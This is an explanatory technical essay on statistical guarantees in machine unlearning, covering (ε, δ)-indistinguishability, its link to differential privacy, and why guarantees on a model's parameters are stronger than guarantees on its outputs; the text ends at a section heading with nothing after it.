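# Statistical indistinguishability in approximate machine unlearning: guarantees on a model's parameters and on its final activations

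## What does it mean for an unlearned model to be statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one?

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of particular training data from a trained machine-learning model. The data to remove make up the *forget set*, and the rest of the training data make up the *retain set*. The usual motive is privacy. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and people who volunteer data for research can withdraw it. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reprints an email in which the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people, tells researchers that participants have withdrawn. An operator may also want to remove examples that an attacker planted or that have the wrong label.

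Even after records are deleted from a database, a model trained on them still carries what it learned from them in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An outsider can sometimes work out from the model alone that a given record was in its training data, an attack called membership inference. The sure remedy is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set, the data that remains. Most of the field uses this *retrained model* as the standard, though some researchers dispute that it is the right one. Retraining can be slow. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, the 2015 paper that gave the field its name, Cao and Yang found that Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took more than a day to retrain after one polluted sample was removed, while their shortcut took less than a second.

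Most of the theory of approximate unlearning defines success statistically, requiring that an observer can barely tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. The observer may see the parameters or only the model's outputs, and the survey *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to sort approximate methods. The definitions below are for an observer who sees the whole model.

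### Why the standard is a distribution

Two training runs on the same data rarely produce the same network. The weights start from random values, and the algorithm reads the data in small batches whose order is also random. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that when many processor threads share the work without synchronising, the order in which they finish can also change the result. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues point out in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) that a different random seed is enough to give slightly different weights. "The retrained model" therefore means the probability distribution over models that training on the retain set produces.

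A difference in weights between an unlearned model and a retrained one doesn't prove that unlearning failed, since two honest retraining runs also differ. Nor would identical weights prove that it succeeded, because different datasets can lead to the same model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed this, and it means a company could claim to have unlearned a record without changing the model. The paper concluded that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm that produced the weights, not of the weights themselves.

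Early definitions did not fully account for randomised learners. Cao and Yang called unlearning complete if the unlearned system gives the same prediction as the retrained system on every possible input, and they measured completeness as the share of test inputs on which the two agree. This criterion is clear for a deterministic learner, but a randomised learner can produce many retrained systems, and Cao and Yang accepted agreement with any one of them.

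The definition in the first version of Bourtoule and colleagues' paper was similarly loose. It required a model that "could have been obtained" without looking at the deleted data, and Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, showed that every model meets this requirement. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so a network has a finite number of possible settings. A network with a million 32-bit parameters, for example, has 2 to the power of 32 million. Someone who has never seen any data could pick a setting at random and, with some tiny positive probability, get the very model that the company was supposed to clean. The original model therefore "could have been obtained" without the data, and the company could meet the requirement by leaving it unchanged.

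The mistake is to consider whether a model is possible rather than how probable it is. Guessing draws uniformly from all parameter settings, which no reasonable training algorithm does. Baumhauer and colleagues suggest adding "with reasonable likelihood" to an informal definition, and their formal definition requires the two distributions over models to be the same. A later version of Bourtoule and colleagues' paper still describes a model that could "plausibly" have come from training without the data, but it also defines this to mean that the distributions are identical.

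### Exact unlearning and its relaxation

Let D be the full training set, F the forget set, and R the retain set, which is D without F. The training algorithm A produces the original model A(D) from the full training set and a retrained model A(R) from the retain set. An unlearning algorithm U takes the original model, the data and the forget set, and returns the unlearned model U(A(D), D, F). Unlearning is *exact* if U(A(D), D, F) and A(R) have the same distribution.

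Ginart and colleagues gave this definition in 2019 for the deletion of single points, and it was the first that made sense for randomised learners. It must hold for every dataset and every point. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still uses the definition, but for whole forget sets. Ginart and colleagues also distinguish deletion requests that are independent of the trained model from requests by an adversary who has studied it, and they call deletion "robust" only if it stays exact in the second case.

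Retraining satisfies the definition trivially, but some simple models allow a much faster method. A naive Bayes classifier works from counts, such as how many malicious scripts contain a certain feature. Cao and Yang's method subtracts the deleted example from each count and recomputes the probabilities, which gives the same result as retraining. For k-means, which groups data around central points, Ginart and colleagues rounded those points to a grid so that deleting one example seldom moves any of them. Their procedure checks whether the deletion would have moved a point, and retrains if so. According to Zhao and colleagues, the only known exact methods for neural networks retrain either the whole model or, where the system consists of several models each trained on a separate part of the data, the ones trained on the deleted examples.

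Approximate unlearning gives up some of the match for speed. The usual measure of how much it gives up is (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which demands two inequalities for every set S of possible models:

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ

The set S can represent any property of a model that an observer might check. Suppose S contains the models that are suspiciously confident about one patient's record, and retraining without that patient yields such a model 2% of the time. With δ = 0, unlearning may yield one at most 2.2% of the time if ε = 0.1, and at most 5.4% if ε = 1. When ε and δ are both zero, the inequalities imply that the two distributions are identical, so unlearning is exact.

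A small ε guarantees little unless δ is also far below one over the number of deletion requests the company expects to handle. For example, a company could retrain the model for most requests but, with probability δ, return the original model unchanged. The probability of any event would then differ by at most δ from its probability under retraining, so the procedure would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With δ = 0.01, it would still ignore about one request in a hundred.

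Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, trace approximate unlearning to the appendix of Ginart and colleagues' paper. That version is one-sided: it limits how much more likely a set of models may be under deletion than under retraining, but retraining may still sometimes give a model that deletion never gives. Seeing such a model would reveal that the company had retrained, which doesn't harm the person whose data was deleted. (The δ in that appendix is a multiplying factor that corresponds to e^−ε here.) Ginart and colleagues left the idea for future work, and Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) took it up in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. They required the bound in both directions, added the additive δ, and proved that a method for linear classifiers meets this definition. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in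 *Descent-to-Delete*, extended the guarantee to long sequences of additions and deletions.

*Certified unlearning* now means unlearning with a proof of this kind. Most approximate methods for neural networks have no such proof. Some ε and δ always exist, since they do for any two distributions, but Zhao and colleagues note that the values are generally unknown. Their definition also applies to one training set and one forget set at a time, whereas Guo and colleagues require a single ε and δ to cover all of them. This matters to people with unusual records, because a bound that holds for a typical forget set may not hold for one that contains their data.

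### What ε allows an observer to do

The values of ε and δ are easier to judge as limits on how well an observer can tell whether a given model was unlearned or retrained. Any test the observer uses amounts to choosing a set S and answering "unlearned" when the model is in S. The test's true-positive rate is the probability that unlearning produces a model in S, and its false-positive rate is the probability that retraining does. By the first inequality, the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ.

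These inequalities cap the observer's accuracy. Let δ = 0, and let p be the false-positive rate and q the false-negative rate, the share of unlearned models that the test misses. The first inequality becomes 1 − q ≤ e^ε p. The second, applied to the models outside S, becomes 1 − p ≤ e^ε q. Adding the two gives p + q ≥ 2/(1 + e^ε). If the model is equally likely to have come from either source, the observer is wrong with probability (p + q)/2, which is at least 1/(1 + e^ε). The observer's accuracy is therefore at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). A positive δ raises this cap to (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

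Unlearning borrowed the definition from differential privacy. *The Symmetric alpha-Stable Privacy Mechanism* (2023) credits Wasserman and Zhou with proving the two inequalities in that field. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) covers δ above zero and shows that the converse also holds, so the (ε, δ) condition is met if every test obeys the limits on its error rates. The guarantee is therefore equivalent to those limits on tests.

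| ε | e^ε | Highest accuracy at even odds | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% | 99% | 15% |

All values are for δ = 0. At ε = 0.1, the observer does barely better than chance. At ε = 5, the guarantee permits near-certain detection and rules out almost nothing except a test that catches most unlearned models with almost no false alarms. The last two columns matter because someone who wants to accuse a company of having used a record needs a test with few false alarms. At ε = 1, such a test can catch very few unlearned models, even though 73% accuracy sounds high.

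Starting from even odds is a convention. With δ still 0, seeing the model can multiply or divide any observer's prior odds by at most e^ε. If an observer starts out thinking there is a one in a thousand chance that the model was once trained on the forget set, then at ε = 1 seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7 in a thousand.

These limits hold for any test, regardless of its computing power or how well the observer knows the data and the code, but they depend on which random choices stay hidden. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, consider an observer who knows the initial weights and the order in which training read the data. Against that observer, the two distributions must be close with both of these fixed, so only the remaining randomness, such as noise that the algorithm adds to its updates, can make the models hard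 to tell apart. An unlearning method that relied on the initial weights being hidden would lose its protection against this observer.

The observer may also try to tell which of two forget sets the company removed, when either removal would leave the same retain set. Each unlearned model is within ε of the same retrained model, so at δ = 0 the two are within 2ε of each other, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues show in developing their auditing method. A certificate of ε = 1 therefore caps the observer's accuracy at 88%, compared with 73% for telling an unlearned model from a retrained one. When δ is above zero, the additive term also grows, from δ to (1 + e^ε)δ.

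### How it differs from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results computed from a database without exposing any one person in it. A training algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, the probability that A(D) falls in any given set of models is at most e^ε times the probability that A(D′) does. This is the earlier inequality with δ = 0, applied to different distributions. Differential privacy compares two runs of training, whereas certified unlearning compares retraining with training followed by a deletion step, which may use the forget set to undo its effect on the model.

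Guo and colleagues point out that if A is differentially private, A(D) is already close to what training without the record would have given, so the deletion step can consist of doing nothing. Differential privacy is therefore sufficient for certified unlearning of a single record. It is not necessary, and their counterexample is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all its training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Anyone who opens the model can read the data, so it provides no privacy. Yet deleting one example takes a single step and leaves exactly the classifier that would have existed without it, with ε = 0. Ginart and colleagues likewise note that even an algorithm that publishes its entire dataset can support deletion.

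The sufficient condition is hard to use in practice. Differential privacy protects one record at a time, while an unlearning guarantee has to cover a forget set of any size, and for k records the privacy parameter grows to kε. An algorithm with ε = 0.1 for one person has ε = 5 for fifty people, which the table shows is little protection. Ginart and colleagues add that the designer must fix the size of the group before training, when nobody knows how many people will ask for deletion, and that a deletion procedure should also hide the number of records, which differential privacy does not do. Differential privacy also lowers accuracy, though Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh showed that differentially private algorithms can unlearn some number of points, called the deletion capacity, without harming it. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023)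 later determined how large that number can be for algorithms of this type. Guo and colleagues place differential privacy and full retraining at two ends of a spectrum. Differential privacy lowers accuracy but requires no computation at deletion, full retraining requires computation at every deletion, and certified unlearning aims for something in between.

Bourtoule and colleagues reject the connection between differential privacy and unlearning. They argue that differential privacy with a non-zero ε lets each record contribute a little to the model, while forgetting requires a contribution of zero. This is a consistent argument for exact unlearning, but it also applies to certified unlearning methods with ε above zero, which leave some trace of the forget set too. Anyone who accepts approximate unlearning therefore accepts some trace and can only dispute how large it may be.

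### The choice of reference

So far, the unlearned model has been compared only with A(R), the output of ordinary retraining. Guo and colleagues make this comparison, as do Zhao and colleagues. It causes a practical difficulty for methods that hide the traces of the forget set under random noise, because ordinary retraining adds no such noise and its absence could reveal which model was retrained. Neel and colleagues therefore apply the same final step to both models, adding noise to each before anyone sees them.

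A second reference model is made by training on the retain set and then running the unlearning procedure with an empty forget set, giving U(A(R), R, ∅). Both models then go through the unlearning procedure and share its effects, such as noise or a few extra training steps, so any remaining difference must come from the forget set. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) allows either this reference or plain retraining.

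Sarmasarkar and colleagues use the most permissive version, in which the reference may be any algorithm that sees only the retain set, provided that the same algorithm is used for every forget set. The other two references are special cases, so a proof against either one also satisfies this definition. A proof under this definition does not, in general, imply a guarantee against either of the other two. A certificate of ε = 0.5 against an algorithm the prover chose may be compatible with a large gap from ordinary retraining, and values of ε from papers with different references are not directly comparable.

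None of the three references has used the forget set, so a model that resembles any of them can reveal little about it. The references differ in what they imply about the model's quality. A procedure that answers every deletion request by resetting the network to random weights would match the permissive reference perfectly, with ε = δ = 0, because an algorithm that ignores its data and outputs random weights counts as one that has seen only the retain set. The procedure would also perfectly match its own run on an empty forget set. It would fail only the comparison with ordinary retraining, which produces a working network. Under the two looser references, a certificate therefore needs a separate measurement of accuracy to show whether the unlearned model is still useful.

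## Is it enough for the unlearned weights to be close to the retrained weights?

The (ε, δ) condition compares probabilities, not the distance between two sets of weights. Researchers often describe unlearning as bringing the weights close to those of a retrained model, and some treat this closeness as equivalent to the condition. Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, define "parameter indistinguishability" as unlearning and retraining giving results that are "very close to each other", and credit the idea to Guo and colleagues. But Guo and colleagues use a nearly identical phrase, "parametric indistinguishability", for a notion they reject, because weights can be very close and still reveal the deleted example. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, distinguish the two ideas and point out that methods that only aim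 to come close to retraining have no formal guarantee of removal.

### A tiny weight that reveals an example

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regressor, a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Their training set has as many examples as the model has inputs. Example 1 has a 1 in the first input, zeros everywhere else and a target of 1. Example 2 has its 1 in the second input and a target of 2, and so on. Training starts with every weight at zero. Only example 3 can change the third weight, because every other example multiplies that weight by zero. The third weight therefore ends up near 3 if example 3 was in the training set, and at exactly 0 if it was not.

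Now suppose a company trains on all the examples and then receives a request to delete example 3. Its unlearning algorithm shrinks the third weight from 3 to 0.001 and gets every other weight exactly right. The unlearned weights are only 0.001 away from the retrained ones, but anyone who inspects the model can see that the third weight is not zero and can tell that example 3 was in the training data. Let S be the set of models whose third weight is not zero. Unlearning produces a model in S with probability 1 and retraining does so with probability 0, so the first inequality in the definition becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which no value of ε can satisfy unless δ is 1. The same would be true if the algorithm shrank the weight to a millionth.

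The same problem affects practical methods. Guo and colleagues' own algorithm for linear classifiers corrects the weights in a single step, which usually brings them close to the retrained optimum but not exactly to it. They prove that the remaining error is small, but warn that its direction may still leak information about the deleted example.

### What noise adds

The remedy is to blur both models with random noise that is large compared with the gap between them. Suppose that unlearning leaves the weights at a distance Δ from where retraining would have put them, and that the company adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of either model before anyone sees it. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, apply a classical formula from differential privacy to this case. For ε up to 1, the two distributions are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable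 if

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With Δ = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, the square root is about 4.84 and σ is about 0.48, so the noise is nearly five times as large as the gap it hides.

To see why this is enough, we can measure a model's position x along the line from the retrained centre to the unlearned one. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities is Δx/σ² − Δ²/(2σ²), which increases with x. It exceeds the chosen ε of 1 only when x is above about 2.4, and unlearning produces a model that far out about once in a million runs, well within the allowance of δ = 10^−5. The formula gives somewhat more noise than necessary. An exact expression, used in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), gives a σ of about 0.37. With σ at 0.48, an observer who starts from even odds can identify a model's source about 54% of the time, compared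 with 100% without noise.

Distance still matters, because the noise has to grow in proportion to it. In the linear regressor, noise with a σ of about 0.005 would hide the leftover 0.001, since the retrained model would then also have a small non-zero weight there. Heinzler and colleagues note that a statistical test can tell the two models apart if the gap is too large for the noise. Oesterling and colleagues' method therefore first moves the weights close to the retrained ones, then uses noise to hide the remaining difference.

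Noise also moves individual models far apart. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, note that noise on d weights typically has a length of about σ√d. In a network with a million weights and σ = 0.48, an unlearned and a retrained model would typically be almost 700 apart, although the centres of their distributions are only 0.1 apart. It is nearly impossible to tell which of these two models was retrained, but trivially easy to do so for Guo and colleagues' regressors, which are only 0.001 apart.

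### The parameter–output gap

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, object to parameter guarantees for a different reason. They argue that approximating the retrained model, however tightly, "licenses no claim about the unlearned model's actual behavior". This objection rests on a gap between parameters and outputs. The paper also argues that companies can forge proofs of unlearning and that guarantees should be placed on outputs rather than parameters.

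Their simplest example is the model f(x) = a·b·x, with parameters a and b. If b alone changes by 0.01, the output changes by 0.01·a·x. With a = 1,000 and x = 1, the output changes by 10, and a larger a would increase the change. The example is less dramatic in relative terms, because if b was 1, the output was 1,000, so both changed by 1%.

For deeper networks, Alkhatib and colleagues cite a theorem from Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*. Let r₁ to r_L be the relative changes in the weights of a network's L layers. The relative change in the output is then at most

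C^L · [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) ⋯ (1 + r_L) − 1]

where C is at least 1 and depends on the network's nonlinearity and on how unevenly its weight matrices stretch their inputs. Changes compound with depth. Even with C = 1, a change of 1% in each of 16 layers allows the output to change by 17%, and with C = 2 it allows a change of more than 11,000 times the output's size.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on how much the outputs change, so it cannot show that they do change this much. For any given network, the limit also falls to zero as the changes in the layers do. The theorem therefore doesn't support Alkhatib and colleagues' statement that an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can cause arbitrarily large changes in the function, unless a more sensitive network may be chosen for each smaller change. They also cite an experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues perturbed networks of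 2 and 16 layers at ten points during training. The damage grew almost exponentially with the size of the perturbation in the 16-layer network and much more mildly in the 2-layer one, but the experiment measured the loss and its gradient, not the outputs.

Alkhatib and colleagues' own experiment is more direct. They flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer of five trained image classifiers, leaving the other layers unchanged. They tried ten flipping rates and reported the largest change that kept the whole weight vector within 2% of the original. They then compared the models on 5,000 ImageNet images.

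| Model | First-layer signs flipped | Change in all weights | Approximate change in first layer | Accuracy lost (points) | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.31% | 28% | 19.5 | 34% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 20% | 1.72% | 89% | 71.4 | 94% |
| ViT-B/16 | 15% | 1.99% | 77% | 11.9 | 24% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50% | 1.56% | 141% | 81.9 | 99% |
| EffNet-B0 | 5% | 1.81% | 45% | 15.3 | 30% |

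The fourth column follows from the flipping rate. Flipping a weight's sign changes it by twice its size, so flipping a share p of a layer's weights changes the layer by about 2√p times its length. The network as a whole can therefore change by only 2% even when one layer that all the others depend on is nearly destroyed. These changes would count as large under Bernstein and colleagues' theorem, which treats each layer separately. Random sign flips are also unlike anything an unlearning algorithm does, but the experiment shows that a small overall distance from the retrained weights is weak evidence of how well a model works.

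Alkhatib and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to every weight and looked for the lowest of eight noise levels that reduced accuracy by at least ten points. At that level, the five models lost between 40 and 77 points. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 81% to 32% with a noise standard deviation of just 0.001. This result is more relevant to certified unlearning, which adds noise on purpose. By the classical formula, noise of that size could hide a gap of only about 0.0002 between the unlearned and retrained weights at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5.

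### Why the gap does not extend to indistinguishability

Alkhatib and colleagues define indistinguishability as a condition on probabilities, but then describe it as driving the unlearned weights as close as possible to the retrained ones. Their evidence concerns only the closeness of the weights, so their conclusion that approximate indistinguishability can't be expected to give approximately equal behaviour does not follow.

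The set S in the inequalities can also be defined by behaviour. Suppose an unlearning procedure always returns the sign-flipped ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of about 62%, while retraining nearly always gives about 81%. If S is the set of models with accuracy below 70%, unlearning lands in S every time and retraining almost never does. The procedure therefore fails the definition for any useful ε and δ, even though its weights might be within 2% of a retrained model's. The pairs of models in the table are examples of what the guarantee rules out. By the data-processing inequality, the guarantee also covers anything an observer can compute from the weights, such as outputs, error rates or the chance of revealing a private fact.

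Dolgova and Stich rely on this to derive a limit on unlearning. Some certificates hold for any starting weights. Under such a certificate, the procedure can be only slightly more likely to end below a chosen level of performance when it starts from random weights than when it starts from trained ones. The probability is at most e^ε times as high, plus 2δ. If the procedure reliably produced a good model in a few steps, it would therefore do the same for a random network, and retraining would be just as fast. This argument works only because the guarantee also constrains the model's behaviour.

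The guarantee weakens as ε grows, and it limits the probability of common events less tightly than that of rare ones. Even at ε = 1, a failure rate of 30% among retrained models could rise to 74% among unlearned ones. Alkhatib and colleagues' argument would be a fair objection to certificates with a large ε. It also applies to the many methods that have no certificate and can offer only closeness to a retrained model.

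### Why two models may still look different

The remaining evidence is a pair of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer. Alkhatib and colleagues applied Koloskova and colleagues' certified method to one model, retrained another for the same number of epochs, and compared the two models' maps for a forgotten image. The maps visibly differ, and Alkhatib and colleagues present this as a failure of the method's guarantee.

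However, the guarantee concerns distributions, and the figure compares only one model from each. Ordinary training runs differ in both weights and behaviour. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a network five times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Each run reached about 91.7% accuracy, but the predictions of any two runs differed on about 8% of the test images. On graphics processors, predictions still differed on 3.7% of the images when runs had identical initial weights and data order, because the hardware is not fully deterministic.

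It is less clear whether saliency maps vary as much. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found considerable differences between the maps of two independently trained copies of the same architecture. But *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that maps made with Grad-CAM, the technique Alkhatib and colleagues used, were highly consistent across ten random seeds of one architecture, so chance may not explain the whole difference. A proper test would compare many unlearned models with many retrained ones and also vary the original model. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) ran unlearning methods on 75 separately trained models and found that the results often depended heavily on the starting model. When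 the task was to forget a whole class, one method's accuracy on the forget set had a standard deviation of roughly 21 points, much more than that of retrained models.

For their certificate, Koloskova and colleagues compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same procedure, which limits the size of the weights and updates, and adds noise at each step. Alkhatib and colleagues' figure shows an ordinary retrained model instead, so even a systematic difference from that model would not refute the certificate.

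That noisy reference may itself perform badly. In one of Koloskova and colleagues' tests, 30 noisy steps reduced the accuracy of a network with about 20,000 parameters almost to zero. After about one epoch of ordinary training on the retain set, though, the network overtook a model being retrained from scratch. When Dolgova and Stich applied the method to a larger network, ViT-Tiny, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 further steps. The certificate can hold in both cases because the reference is damaged in the same way.

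## Which guarantee is stronger, the one on parameters or the one on final activations?

The guarantee on parameters is stronger. If an unlearned model's parameters are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained model's, so are its outputs, with the same ε and δ. The reverse does not hold, because models with different parameters can give identical outputs. Most users see only a model's answers, but anyone who downloads, steals or inspects the model can read its parameters.

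### Strong and weak unlearning

Baumhauer and colleagues drew the distinction in 2020, while studying how to remove a whole class from a classifier, such as one person from a face-recognition system. Their classifiers produce a *logit* for each class, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability. They define unlearning as giving the model the same distribution over parameters as a model trained without the class. *Weak unlearning* requires only that the logits have the same distribution when the model receives a random input. They proposed the weaker definition because it is hard to understand how neural networks represent knowledge internally, which may make the full definition unachievable for now. They describe unlearning as the white-box variant, for an observer who can read the parameters, and weak unlearning as the black-box variant, for one who can only send inputs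 and see outputs.

Both definitions require identical distributions, which corresponds to ε = δ = 0. In their survey, Xu and colleagues use similar terms for approximate unlearning. *Strong unlearning* makes the parameter distributions approximately indistinguishable, and *weak unlearning* does this only for the final activations. They rank weak unlearning as the easiest target, but note that it cannot guarantee any forgetting in the internal parameters.

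Other papers use "strong" and "weak" differently. For Neel and colleagues, the words describe how running time grows over a long series of updates while accuracy holds steady. An algorithm is strong if the running time of the i-th update grows at most logarithmically with i, and weak if it grows polynomially. Mercuri and colleagues repeat this usage. Even the weak algorithms in Neel and colleagues' paper have a guarantee on parameters, so they count as strong unlearning in Xu and colleagues' sense. Ahmed and colleagues blur the distinction between parameters and outputs by explaining "parameter indistinguishability" as mimicking the retrained model "in terms of output space". The terms *parameter-level* and *output-level* avoid these ambiguities.

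### Why the parameter-level guarantee implies the output-level one

Let W be the random parameters of the unlearned model and W′ those of the retrained model. Let g be anything that an observer can compute from the parameters, such as the model's answers to a list of questions. For any set T of possible answers, let S be the set of parameters w for which g(w) is in T. The answers fall in T exactly when the parameters fall in S, so

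Pr[g(W) ∈ T] = Pr[W ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[W′ ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(W′) ∈ T] + δ

Swapping W and W′ gives the other inequality. Since T was arbitrary, the answers are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

The proof also works if the observer picks inputs at random or the company adds noise to the answers, as long as these random choices, r, are independent of the model. The inequality holds for each fixed r, and averaging over r leaves ε and δ unchanged. The random input in Baumhauer and colleagues' definition is one such choice, so their observation that unlearning implies weak unlearning is the special case with ε = δ = 0.

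In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) state the same rule but warn that certified guarantees do not readily extend to adversarial inputs, which are images with tiny changes chosen to affect a model's answer. The proof covers these inputs too, because an attacker searches for such a change by computing something from the model.

Their warning rests partly on a theorem about individual models. It gives a probability of 2δ/(1 − e^−ε) that an adversarial example found against a particular model is at least e^2ε times as likely under one procedure as under the other. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, this is about 3 in 100,000. This figure can only be an upper limit, because two identical distributions satisfy the definition for any δ and never produce such a case. Hsu and colleagues also measure how often one unlearned and one retrained model disagree near a given image, and assume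 that exact unlearning would reduce this disagreement to zero. But Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that separate retraining runs also disagree with each other. The warning is sound for a company that has compared outputs only on the original images, since that comparison provides a much weaker guarantee than one on parameters.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, prove the same ordering for a different measure. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that seeing Y reveals about X. If F is the forget set and y is some fact about it that an attacker wants to know, then

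I(y; outputs) ≤ I(F; outputs) ≤ I(F; weights)

Both steps follow from the data-processing inequality. The outputs contain no more information about y than about the whole forget set, and no more about the forget set than the weights do. Golatkar and colleagues derive numerical bounds on how much information about the forget set the outputs and the weights contain.

Mutual information is an average over possible forget sets, so it can hide rare failures. If one forget set in a thousand leaks ten bits and the rest leak nothing, the average is only 0.01 bits. A certificate that covers every forget set with the same ε and δ does not have this weakness.

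### Why the converse fails

Baumhauer and colleagues describe how a company could exploit the weaker definition. When asked to delete some data, the company trains a new model without them, stores it in one file with the original, and uses only the new model to answer queries. The outputs have exactly the right distribution, so no test of them could detect the original model, but anyone who opens the file can find it. Baumhauer and colleagues conclude that weak unlearning is a suitable standard only for companies acting in good faith. Golatkar and colleagues similarly say that adding noise to the outputs or hiding one class is "not proper forgetting", because the information remains in the model.

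The size of the file might expose this company, but the output-level guarantee can also hold without the parameter-level one when the two models are the same size. Alkhatib and colleagues used the model f(x) = a·b·x in their argument about distance. With (a, b) = (1, 1) or (2, 0.5), this model outputs x for every input x. Suppose retraining always gives (1, 1) and unlearning always gives (2, 0.5). The output-level guarantee then holds with ε = δ = 0, but anyone who reads a can tell the models apart with certainty, so the parameter-level guarantee fails for every δ below 1.

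The parameters could even store personal data. If a deleted patient was 47 years old, the unlearned model could be (47, 1/47), and its output would still be x. Golatkar and colleagues use the term *null space* for a set of weights that give the same outputs. They point out that the forget set may affect where in this space the weights end up, and that an attacker who can read the weights may exploit this.

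Further training can also expose the difference. Suppose someone fine-tunes both models on an example with input 1 and target 2, using half the squared error as the loss. Both models start with an output of 1. The gradient is (ab − 2)·b = −b for a, and −a for b. One gradient step of size 0.1 therefore adds 0.1b to a and 0.1a to b:

- (1, 1) becomes (1.1, 1.1), with an output of 1.21.
- (2, 0.5) becomes (2.05, 0.7), with an output of 1.435.

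The second model moves about twice as far towards the target, although no query could have told the two apart beforehand. A customer who can fine-tune a model through an online service may therefore learn things that they couldn't learn from its original answers. The relearning test uses this by measuring how quickly an unlearned model regains what it lost. Unlike the output-level guarantee, the parameter-level guarantee limits what this test can find, because fine-tuning is another computation on the parameters.

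### Levels of access

There are other kinds of access besides reading the parameters and seeing the outputs. The table orders them from most to least revealing.

| What the observer sees | Who might see it | What a match at this level can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the system stores | Someone who breaks into the company's servers | Nothing that the company has kept |
| Released parameters | Anyone who downloads the model | Secret copies and cached calculations |
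| Activations of every layer, on all inputs | A researcher with a tool that displays them | Weights that no input brings into use |
| All outputs jointly | A user with unlimited queries | Hidden representations and speed of relearning |
| Outputs on a finite set of queries | A user with a limited budget | Answers to other inputs |
| Output on one random input | Someone who sees an answer but not the question | Which answer belongs to which input |

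An observer at any level could compute what the levels below reveal, sometimes using extra randomness. By the proof above, a guarantee at one level therefore implies those below it, with the same ε and δ, as long as the reference model stays the same. A guarantee does not imply those at higher levels.

Activations reveal less than parameters because some weights may never affect them. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that input is negative for every possible image, the unit's outgoing weights are always multiplied by zero and could take any value without changing any activation. Activations still reveal more than outputs. In a two-layer network that computes a·b·x, the hidden representation is a·x. The models (a, b) = (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both output x, but their hidden representations are x and 2x.

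The activations in the table include those of the last layer. An observer who sees only an intermediate layer may not be able to compute the outputs, which also depend on the later weights. A guarantee on one hidden layer alone therefore neither implies the output-level guarantee nor follows from it.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on which outputs it covers. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (1, 2) and (11, 12) give the same probabilities. Such a shift could carry information that the probabilities don't contain. A guarantee on logits therefore implies one on probabilities, which implies one on the predicted label, but the reverse implications don't hold. Baumhauer and colleagues use logits, while Golatkar and colleagues allow either logits or probabilities.

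A guarantee on a finite set of queries covers only those queries. A model could behave exactly like a retrained one except that it outputs a patient's file when given the right record number, and any set of queries without that number would not reveal this. Nobody could check all outputs. Computers store inputs in a fixed number of bits, so the number of possible inputs is finite in principle, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

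### Why matching on single queries is not enough

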